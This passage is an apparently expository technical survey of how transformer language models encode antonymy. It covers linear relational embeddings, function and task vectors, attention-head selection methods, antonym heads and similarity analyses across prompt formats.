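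$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map moves *hot* by (0, −2) and *cold* by (0, 2), so it turns each into the other. It also works for other topics and strengths, turning (6, 2) into (6, −2), and it leaves a neutral word like *lukewarm*, at (3, 0), unchanged.

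If applying a linear map twice returns every vector to its starting point, the map keeps some directions and reverses the others. It could model antonymy only if the vectors for opposites match in the directions it keeps and differ in sign in the directions it reverses. The map also gives only one output for each vector, so it could not turn *old* into both *new* and *young* unless the context had already given *old* a different activation in each case.

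### Estimating the map from the model itself

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's computation is close to a linear map. Given "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts *trumpet*. Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of *Miles Davis* in an early or middle layer, and let $o$ be the final activation from which the model predicts the next word. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the model computes $o$ from $s$ by some function $F$.

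$F$ involves many layers and is not linear, but any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. For example, $F(s) = s^2$ has a slope of 6 at $s = 3$. The straight line through that point with that slope gives $F(3.1) \approx 9 + 6 \times 0.1 = 9.6$, and the true value is 9.61. The approximation is worse further away. At $s = 5$, the line gives 21, but the true value is 25. When the input and output are vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number.

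Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results to get a matrix $W$. They averaged the matching constants to get a vector $b$, and then used the same $W$ and $b$ for every other subject:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

They call this a linear relational embedding, or LRE. The number $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, compensates for the averaged Jacobian's tendency to underestimate how much the output changes. The formula can work only if $F$ is close to the same linear function for all subjects, which is the hypothesis they wanted to test. $W$ and $b$ come from the model's computation, so no probe could memorise the training labels, although they did search for the best layer for each relation.

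They scored each map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. *Causality* measures whether the map can be used in reverse to control the model. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final activation $o'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculated how to change $s$:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

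The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ approximately reverses $W$, using only the strongest directions of $W$. The researchers then added $\Delta s$ to the activation for *Miles Davis* and ran the model. The causality score is the share of these edits that make the new answer the model's top prediction.

The dataset has 47 relations, and each map was tested only on examples that the model itself answered correctly. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

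| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Object → broader category | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Adjective → antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

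Almost half of the relations had a faithfulness above 0.60, and antonymy was among them. GPT-J answered about 64 of the 100 adjectives correctly, and a single map reproduced its answer for more than two-thirds of the adjectives the map was tested on. A map could not reach this score by repeating one or a few common answers, because the 100 adjectives have 95 different antonyms. Only the first token of an answer is scored, which can inflate the results when many answers share a first token, but each of the 95 antonyms begins with a different one.

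GPT-J could correctly name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They suggest that relations with very many possible answers, such as people's names, may need several layers of nonlinear processing. A model can therefore apply a relation successfully even if no single linear map describes how it does so.

They also tried a constant offset from $s$ to $o$, which was less faithful than the LRE for every broad type of relation. They give no separate offset score for antonyms, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.69 depends on the matrix. They also do not report whether the antonym map works in both directions on the same pairs, turning *hot* into *cold* and *cold* into *hot*. Testing this would show whether the model does something like flipping a polarity coordinate.

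### Where the relation is in the map

The antonym map $W$ summarises what many layers do to a word when the rest of the prompt calls for its antonym, so its success does not mean that the model stores a matrix for "opposite of". The causality test changes the word and keeps the relation fixed. For example, an edit might make the activation for *hot* resemble the one for *big*, so that the model answers *small*, but the model is still producing an antonym. The score of 0.86 shows that GPT-J uses the information about the word that the map reads, but it does not identify an activation that represents antonymy.

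Many of these maps also appear to be less specific than their names suggest. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained maps for the same 47 relations and applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations. Several maps reproduced more than 70% of the answers for a relation they were not trained on. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personality trait overlapped. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because *greatest* starts with the same token as *great*. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode separate relations.

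This explanation fits antonymy less well than it fits gender. A broad property can identify the answer when there are only two or ten possibilities, but "is an adjective" does not distinguish *cold* from 94 other candidates, so the map has to preserve what the input word is about.

The constant $b$ may account for much of the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) compared maps with and without a constant on GPT-J, using 40 categories of 50 word pairs each. The matrix alone was enough for many relations between forms of a word, while adding the constant generally helped more with semantic and factual relations.

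Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested the two parts separately on OLMo 3 7B. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and estimated one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. When they kept its constant but replaced the term $\beta W s$ with the one from the largest-city map, the result was still 12. The constant alone produced no correct capitals. In the reverse test, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. In these maps, the matrix mainly supplies information about the country, and the constant largely determines whether the output is a capital or a largest city.

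The linear maps for antonymy and synonymy cannot differ only in their constants. If they had the same matrix, switching from synonyms to antonyms would change each candidate's score by a fixed amount, whatever the input word (ignoring the model's final rescaling of the activation). But the switch has to raise the score of *small* relative to *large* when the input is *big*, and do the reverse when the input is *little*. No fixed set of changes does both, so the matrices must also differ.

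### Why some relations are more linear than others

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that linear maps work best for relations whose words often occur together in the training text. They studied 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for answer frequency alone.

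Causality was usually above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference how early in training a relation reached the threshold. A model can be accurate on a relation that has no good linear map. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but the map's causality was only 0.44. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

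Merullo and colleagues left out relations between words, so their thresholds may not apply to antonyms. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga found that antonyms have a strong tendency to occur together, and the causality score of 0.86 in GPT-J is what we would expect if the pattern Merullo and colleagues found also held for antonyms. Researchers estimate the map from eight examples and test it on other words, so frequent pairing would not make it a list of memorised pairs. The map could still work for common opposites and fail for rare ones.

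Rohweder and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which a relation is linear when the subject alone already makes the answer more likely. They gave OLMo 3 7B the neutral prompt "X is known for" and computed averaged Jacobians for each type of subject, such as countries or people. They then applied these Jacobians to each subject and checked how highly they ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as the country's capital. This "entity lens" uses no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation-specific maps. The rank correlation between faithfulness and how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text was only 0.46.

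The result varies between models. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-J, and in Qwen3 8B the entity lens did worse than the logit lens, a simpler method that passes an intermediate activation directly through the model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. The entity lens also worked poorly for relations with very few or very many possible answers.

Rohweder and colleagues excluded adjectives because "hot is known for" makes little sense as a prompt. If their explanation extends to antonyms, the activation for *hot* already favours *cold* before the model reads a request for an opposite. That could be true just because the two words are strongly associated, and the prompt would still have to make the model choose *cold* over other associated words such as *warm*.

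### Whether the map depends on wording

Hernandez and colleagues repeated their experiment with different prompt templates for four relations, which did not include antonymy. For superlatives, faithfulness was 0.93 with "The superlative form of X is" and 0.92 when they phrased the prompt as a question. It also changed little for capitals, sports and occupations. But they estimated a new map for each template, so these results show that a good map exists for each wording, not that the same map works for all of them.

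Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that wording sometimes matters. They consider the Jacobian a crude approximation and train a linear probe instead. The probe takes the model's activation for a sentence without any question and learns to predict the probabilities the model would give each answer if the question were added. It therefore learns to match the model's answers even when they are wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was poor at recognising subjective statements, but its mistaken answers were still approximately linear in its middle layers.

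The probe closely matched Llama's answers about the tense of a sentence but matched those of the smaller Gemma 2 2B less well. Rephrasing the question affected some relations more than others. Valer and colleagues tested properties of whole sentences, such as tense and truth, so it is still unknown whether a map for antonyms would still work if the wording changed.

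## Which attention heads carry the relation when a prompt gives examples?

The linear maps in the previous section describe what a model does to a word once the rest of the prompt has fixed the relation, but not how the relation gets from the prompt to the position where the model predicts its answer. In "hot → cold, big →", attention heads have to carry to the final arrow both the word *big* and some information that the relation is between opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the information about the relation.

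### From examples to a function vector

To find the attention heads that carry the relation, researchers mainly use activation patching. They save an activation from one run of the model and substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the activation has a causal effect on it.

They start with prompts that work. For antonyms, these contain solved pairs and a new word, and the model's top prediction is the right answer. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they average the head's output at the last token over the set $P_t$ of working prompts for task $t$:

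$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts contain different words, so the average mostly loses what is specific to any one word and keeps what the prompts share. That includes the relation, if the head carries it, but also the language and layout of the prompts.

Next, they break the prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →". The examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the right answer, *slow*, becomes less likely. They run the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the output of a single head with its average from the working prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

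$$\text{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde{p}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect on one prompt. Shuffling the answers is a good way to corrupt the prompt because it preserves the layout and the general kind of answer, so a head that carries only those adds little when patched in. But shuffling doesn't hide the task completely. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of shuffled prompts correctly, averaged over the six main tasks. Capital cities in the answer positions suggest the task even when each city follows the wrong country.

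Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for each task, and then over the set $T$ of all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}_{\ell j} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \; \text{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities for three heads and two tasks, antonyms and capitals. The first two rows show the probability of the right answer on two shuffled antonym prompts, before and after patching each head.

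| | Before | Head 1 patched | Head 2 patched | Head 3 patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast → *slow* | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| tall → *short* | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean rise, antonyms | | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Mean rise, capitals | | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average indirect effect | | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Head 2 helps more with antonyms than head 1, but head 1 has the higher average because it also helps with capitals. The ranking therefore favours heads that are useful on many tasks and can leave out a head that matters only for antonyms.

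Todd and colleagues kept the 10 highest-ranking of GPT-J's 448 heads, and up to 100 in the largest Llama 2 model. In GPT-J, most of them are in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of this set of heads, $A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads is the same for every task, but their average outputs differ from task to task, so each task has its own vector. The researchers add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, usually about a third of the way through the model, and let the remaining layers run.

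### What the antonym vector does

When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to zero-shot prompts, GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer instead raised it to only 9.5%. On shuffled prompts, the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. In the largest Llama 2 model, it raised zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

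These percentages cover only inputs that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. They measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers, and the model's accuracy on all inputs would be lower.

Zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J varied widely by task. It was 83.2% for capital cities, 70.5% for capital letters, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for French translation and 19.7% for past tenses. These figures come from a separate experiment, in which the six tasks averaged 52%. The antonym vector, a middling case, worked on about half of the words for which GPT-J can produce an antonym from examples.

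The vector also works in ordinary sentences. The researchers inserted a word into a sentence, added the antonym vector at the last token and at each token GPT-J then generated, and checked whether the word's antonym appeared among the next five tokens.

| Sentence | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
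| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most striking because a synonym would normally complete the sentence, but with the vector the model gives an antonym about half the time. However, the scoring is lenient, and a continuation such as "not cold" would count as a success for *hot* even though it correctly describes the word.

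They also tried 20 other prompt templates, with different prefixes and separators around the inputs and answers. Average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. The vectors still work after this kind of change, but somewhat less well, and the results vary widely between cases. Every template still has a word followed by an open-ended answer, so this is a milder test than switching to multiple-choice questions.

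One of their experiments shows a limit specific to antonyms. They built vectors for two-part tasks, such as taking the last country in a list and naming its capital, by adding and subtracting the vectors of simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The constructed vector produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when GPT-J was given ten examples. The equivalent vector for "the antonym of the last word" worked 7% of the time, compared with 25% with ten examples. The antonym vector therefore does not combine reliably with an instruction about which word to use.

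### Why one vector can work in both directions

The same antonym vector turns *big* into *small* and *small* into *big*, which a constant offset between word vectors cannot do. The function vector can do this because many layers run after the researchers add it, and it can change how those layers process the word.

A small example shows how this could work. Let $p$ be a word's polarity, with $p = 1$ for *hot* and $p = -1$ for *cold*. Let $s$ be the switch, normally 0, and suppose that adding the function vector sets it to 1. A later MLP can compute

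$$p' = p - 2\max(0,\; p + s - 1) + 2\max(0,\; -p + s - 1)$$

With $s = 0$, both maxima are zero and the polarity stays the same. With $s = 1$, *hot* gives $1 - 2 + 0 = -1$ and *cold* gives $-1 - 0 + 2 = 1$. Adding the same $s$ therefore lowers the polarity of *hot* and raises that of *cold*. A purely linear layer could not do this, because adding $s$ would have the same effect on every word. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ makes it possible because it returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

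Todd and colleagues have experimental evidence that later layers do the mapping. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply to almost nothing in late ones. This drop fits the explanation that a function vector acts as a switch, which needs later layers to respond to it. An offset that pointed directly at the answer should work just as well near the end, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. The drop does not identify which components respond.

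They also examined what the vectors contain by passing them directly through the output layer. Most yield possible answers, such as *Moscow* and *Bangkok* for capitals. The antonym vector yields *lesser*, *counterpart*, *wrong*, *negate* and *destroy*, mostly words about contrast or reversal. The antonym vector could hardly encode particular answers, since almost any adjective can be the answer to some antonym question.

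To test whether these words explain the vector's effect, the researchers constructed new vectors that gave the same output probabilities. A vector that matched only the antonym vector's top 100 words achieved 4.8% accuracy, so making those words more likely is not enough to reproduce the effect. A vector that matched the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens achieved 39.6%, not far below the original's 48.2%. This second result is harder to interpret because the new vector may be an imperfect copy of the original. The vectors have only 4,096 entries, so matching 50,000 probabilities almost exactly leaves little freedom in the new vector's direction.

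### Replacing the whole activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar effect without singling out any heads. Their preprint appeared on the same day as Todd and colleagues'. In their account, early layers compress the examples into a "task vector", and later layers apply it to the new word.

To separate the stages, they give the model a set of examples followed by an unrelated dummy word, such as *plum*, and an arrow. They save the entire residual stream at this arrow after some middle layer. Then they run the model on only the real word and an arrow, and replace the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one. The second prompt contains no examples, and the saved activation contains no information about the real word, so if the model answers correctly, the saved activation must have conveyed the task.

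Across 18 tasks, models given the saved activation, or task vector, kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they achieved with the examples in view. For antonyms, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 74% with the task vector, 80% with ordinary examples and 19% with neither. The other LLaMA and Pythia models scored between 33% and 37% with neither. The models often gave an antonym after seeing only a word and an arrow, perhaps because a word makes its opposite likely. The task vector's contribution is the improvement over this baseline. That improvement is smaller for antonyms than for tasks like turning *go* into *going*, where the baseline was zero.

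These results look much better than the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues obtained with an averaged residual stream, but the two procedures differ. Hendel and colleagues replace the activation rather than add to it, use one set of examples at a time, and search for the best layer in each model. Their activation also contains everything the model has written to that position so far, including the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Their results are therefore good evidence that the task information is present at the last token, but they do little to identify where it came from.

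They also checked whether the task vector stays the same when the examples change. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they computed 50 vectors for each task, using different examples and dummy words. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. This is a form of stability, but it could partly reflect the vocabulary that prompts for one task share. Prompts that capitalize letters contain different text from prompts with French words, so their activations could form separate clusters even if the model did not encode the task. Comparing antonyms with synonyms would be a stricter test because both tasks can use the same input words, but the 18 tasks did not include synonyms.

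Another test patched in a vector for a different task from the one shown in the prompt's examples. When the examples were past tenses and the vector was for forms like *going*, the model's output matched the vector's task 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. None of the three pairs involved antonyms, but the results show that a vector can override examples that are still in the prompt, much as the antonym vector overrode a request for a synonym.

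### Function vector heads and induction heads

Before this work, the leading explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt involved induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains *Miles Davis* and later *Miles*, the head makes *Davis* more likely.

A model cannot complete a new antonym pair by copying alone. In "hot → cold, big →", an induction head at the last arrow would match it to the first arrow and promote *cold*, the answer to the earlier example, instead of the opposite of *big*. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected also attend to earlier answers, so they can be hard to tell apart from induction heads by their attention alone.

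Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* To score induction, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Random tokens give a head no meaning to use, so a high score reflects pure pattern matching. They scored function vector heads by average indirect effect, and took the top 2% of heads on each measure.

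In seven of the 12 models, none of the top function vector heads were also top induction heads, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Experiments that remove one kind of head could therefore give misleading results, because some of the removed heads may also do the other job.

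Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over all the tasks, which erases information about the particular task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with examples. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

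Earlier studies had given induction heads the main role partly because they compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In most of the models, removing induction heads worsened this score more than removing function vector heads did. Copying names and phrases helps a model predict late tokens in a long text, but it is a different skill from working out a relation from ten examples.

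Checkpoints saved during the training of the Pythia models suggest how the two types are connected. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had first been strong induction heads, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that copying is a simple mechanism that some heads learn first and later replace. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, plus others, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores.

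The main accuracy figures are averages over 19 tasks, so they show that this small group of heads matters for following examples in general, but not that any head in it is specific to opposites.

### How far the choice of heads depends on the method

Different methods of finding the heads that carry a relation only partly agree, although they should select the same ten if ten heads really carried it. For GPT-J, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a selection method that shared only five or six of its ten heads with those chosen by average indirect effect. Ranking heads by the raw size of their deviation failed completely on capitals, because it picked heads whose outputs were large for reasons unrelated to the task.

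The larger discrepancy comes from *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026). They worked with models trained to follow instructions, and their prompts contain a written instruction, such as "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite", instead of solved examples. Measuring indirect effects is slow because the model has to run once for every head on every prompt. They instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which runs the model once and then works backwards from the answer, dividing the credit for it among the components that contributed. They picked out the words that define the task by hand and ranked each head by the credit that flows through its attention to those words.

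LRP was about 500 times faster than patching and identified mostly different heads. Vectors built from 20 of the LRP heads worked better in all three models tested, by up to 19 percentage points. The advantage was greatest on tasks such as translation and capitalisation, for which the heads with the largest average indirect effects worked badly. It largely disappeared when the researchers chose a separate set of heads for each task. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from averaging over tasks, as with head 2 in the invented example, rather than from patching itself.

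Speed does not explain why LRP and patching identify different heads either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested a fast, gradient-based approximation of activation patching in Llama 3.1 70B, and its top 20 heads overlapped by 95% with those from full patching. A fast method can therefore find nearly the same heads if it estimates the same quantity. LRP measures which heads draw on the words that define the task, while patching measures which heads can repair a broken prompt on their own.

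Pham and colleagues also questioned the last step of Todd and colleagues' method, which adds up the average outputs of heads from several layers and inserts the total at one layer. They raised accuracy by up to 16 points by inserting each head's average at that head's own location instead. The same change helped in GPT-J, where *Attention Mean Fields* reports an average of 0.570 for separate insertion and 0.442 for a single sum. A single function vector conveniently summarizes what these heads do, but some of their effect depends on where each one acts.

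In their list of antonym failures, one model made 41 errors with heads chosen by LRP and inserted separately. In 17 of these it gave a synonym of the expected answer, for example *bad* instead of *evil* as the opposite of *goodness*. Another nine were beginnings such as *un* or *non* that could have led to a valid opposite. Only six were synonyms of the input, like *enormous* for *huge*, and three were copies of it. Counting the first two groups as correct would raise accuracy to 96%. Scoring against one expected word probably also lowers the 48.2% for GPT-J, so that figure may understate how often the vector induces the right relation.

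Average indirect effects can also hide opposing influences. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples, using three Pythia models. The prompts label pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeds 7. Some of these heads, the "writers", support the right label, while others, the "cancellers", suppress it. Deleting the cancellers increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, although the models were not much better than chance before the deletion.

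Wang found six heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that worked against the right answer on one family of number rules but supported it on antonyms. Deleting them while the model solved antonyms lowered the right antonym's score by 1.56, which would divide its odds by almost five if the other scores stayed the same. Wang did not select heads by average indirect effect, so these heads may differ from the function vector heads of Todd and colleagues. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a head always carries the same relation.

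### Heads whose weights compute opposites

A function vector head responds to the examples and helps specify the task, but some other component has to turn *big* into *small*. One candidate is an "antonym head", whose fixed weights map words to their opposites.

Researchers can find these heads without a prompt by multiplying a word's vector, such as the one for *hot*, by a head's matrix, passing the result through the model's output layer and checking which word scores highest. In a test on 54 pairs of common opposites, the best head in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the antonym first among the 108 words a little over 60% of the time. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as giving *soft* for *loud* when the listed antonym was *quiet*. Eleven of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters appeared to contain such a head. In the other two, both very small,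 the best heads promoted related words in general, whether synonyms or antonyms.

The matrices of these heads resemble the polarity-flipping map from the previous section. Most of their strongest directions have negative eigenvalues, and a negative eigenvalue means the matrix reverses vectors along that direction. The reversed directions may encode polarity, while the remaining ones preserve the topic. Manipulating the reversed directions to confirm this gave inconclusive results.

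Weights show what a head would do if it attended to a word, but not whether it does so in practice. To test this by ablation, four of the models were given a list of opposites (such as "true false", "hot cold", "tall short"), with one head at a time replaced by its average output. In two of the four, ablating the head with the best antonym score did the most damage to the prediction of the second word in each pair. In the other two, a different head mattered more, possibly one that helps the model recognise the pattern of the list.

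Antonym heads could be among the later components that a function vector activates. The vector might lead such a head to attend to the input word, and the head's weights would then supply the opposite. No experiment described here tests this connection. If it exists, the model holds the relation both as an activation that indicates the current task is antonymy and as weights that can compute opposites. Only the activation can vary between prompts, because the weights are fixed after training.

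### Looking for antonymy in groups of sparse features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for relations among the features of sparse autoencoders rather than among attention heads. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across a prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a possible module for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

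To test a module, they zero out the features for the relation in the prompt and amplify those for another relation. If the prompt asks for China's language and the model answers *Beijing*, the switch from language to capital has worked. The table shows how often the model switched to each relation while keeping the original country or word.

| Target relation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 93% on average |
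| Translation into Spanish, French or German | 98% on average |
| First letter of a verb | 81% |
| Capitalised form of a verb | 31% |
| Past tense | 0% |
| Synonym | 0% |
| Antonym | 0% |

Gemma answered all of these questions correctly without intervention, so the failures do not mean that it lacks the relations. Deng and colleagues suggest that the successful modules work by promoting a particular kind of output, such as currencies or French words. Synonymy and antonymy have no such set of outputs, since almost any word could be the answer to some question. Deng and colleagues argue that attention heads are more likely to carry such relations, and cite the antonym and past-tense function vectors of Todd and colleagues as support.

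The explanation fits the antonym vector, whose decoded words suggest contrast in general rather than specific answers. The comparison with past tense is weaker because the past-tense vector had the lowest accuracy of the six function vectors in GPT-J, at 19.7%. Past tense is therefore not a clear example of a relation that heads capture well.

The zeros are also limited evidence that antonymy has no feature-based code. The test used only eight verbs, and the researchers chose the features for each relation partly by hand, from groups that were sparse and strongly correlated. In Llama, Diera and Scherp could control a probe's antonym labels with 256 features, although they did not test the model's own answers. Heads and features could also both carry the relation. The autoencoders in Gemma describe the residual stream, which includes the heads' outputs, so a head's signal could be spread over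 many features or appear in features that the filter removed. Deng and colleagues intervened only on features, so the case for heads in Gemma rests on results from other models.

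## Does the representation stay the same when the prompt format changes?

Todd and colleagues tried only templates in which the model read a word and then produced an open-ended answer, so their results don't show whether a multiple-choice question about opposites produces the same function vector. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with open-ended prompts in English and in another language, and with multiple-choice prompts in English. They conclude that function vectors mix the relation with the format, while concept vectors encode the relation more stably. They based both findings on how similar the activations were.

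### Scoring a head by how it groups prompts

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from cognitive neuroscience, measures how similar a model component's activations are across prompts, without interpreting the individual activations. Researchers then check how well the pattern of similarities matches the one they would expect if the component encoded a given property.

An antonym prompt and a synonym prompt, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, give four prompts and six pairs. The "same relation" column in the table shows the pattern expected for a head that encodes the relation. The last two columns give the cosine similarities for two invented heads.

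| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head that groups by relation | Head that groups by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synonym open-ended, synonym multiple-choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym open-ended | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
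| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head's score is the Spearman correlation between its column and the "same relation" column. Spearman's method replaces each number with its rank. In every column here, the four zeros share rank 2.5 and the two ones share rank 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so a zero is 1 below average and a one is 2 above. To get the correlation, we multiply the two deviations for each pair, add up the products, and divide by 12, the total for two identical columns:

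$$\rho_{\text{relation}} = \frac{2(2)(2) + 4(-1)(-1)}{12} = 1$$

$$\rho_{\text{format}} = \frac{2(2)(-1) + 2(-1)(2) + 2(-1)(-1)}{12} = -0.5$$

A head that grouped prompts purely by format would score −0.5 in the small example but about 0 in the real experiment. The real experiment has seven relations, three formats and 50 prompts for each combination, for a total of 1,050 prompts and 550,725 pairs. In the small example, two prompts in the same format always have different relations, so grouping by format lowers the score. In the full set, about one pair in seven shares a relation whether or not the formats match, so grouping by format neither raises nor lowers the score.

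A perfect head would not score 1 either. Half a million measured similarities are almost never tied, while the expected pattern contains only zeros and ones. If every same-relation pair ranked above every other pair, and a share $p$ of all pairs had the same relation, the score would be

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.142$, this is about 0.60, so a score of 0.5 would be close to the maximum.

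A head can also get a positive score without any invariance to format. Suppose its outputs were alike only when both the relation and the format matched, and all its other similarities were in random order. It would still score about 0.2, because a third of the same-relation pairs also share a format. Since the score uses only ranks, a high score requires only that prompts with the same relation produce more similar activations than prompts with different relations. Two antonym prompts could still produce noticeably different activations, so the similarities themselves matter as well as the score.

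### Function vectors group by format, concept vectors by relation

Opiełka and colleagues scored every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They took the $K$ heads with the highest scores, the set $A_{\text{CV}}$, and added up their outputs at the last token of each prompt $p$:

$$\text{CV}(p) = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A_{\text{CV}}} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

This is the prompt's concept vector. The prompt's function vector is the same kind of sum, taken over the heads with the largest average indirect effects. Todd and colleagues measured those effects only on open-ended prompts, but Opiełka and colleagues averaged them over all three formats, which makes heads that work in every format more likely to be selected. They also used far fewer heads than Todd and colleagues did. For their similarity comparisons, they used five for Llama 70B, two for Qwen 72B and one for each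 of the smaller models.

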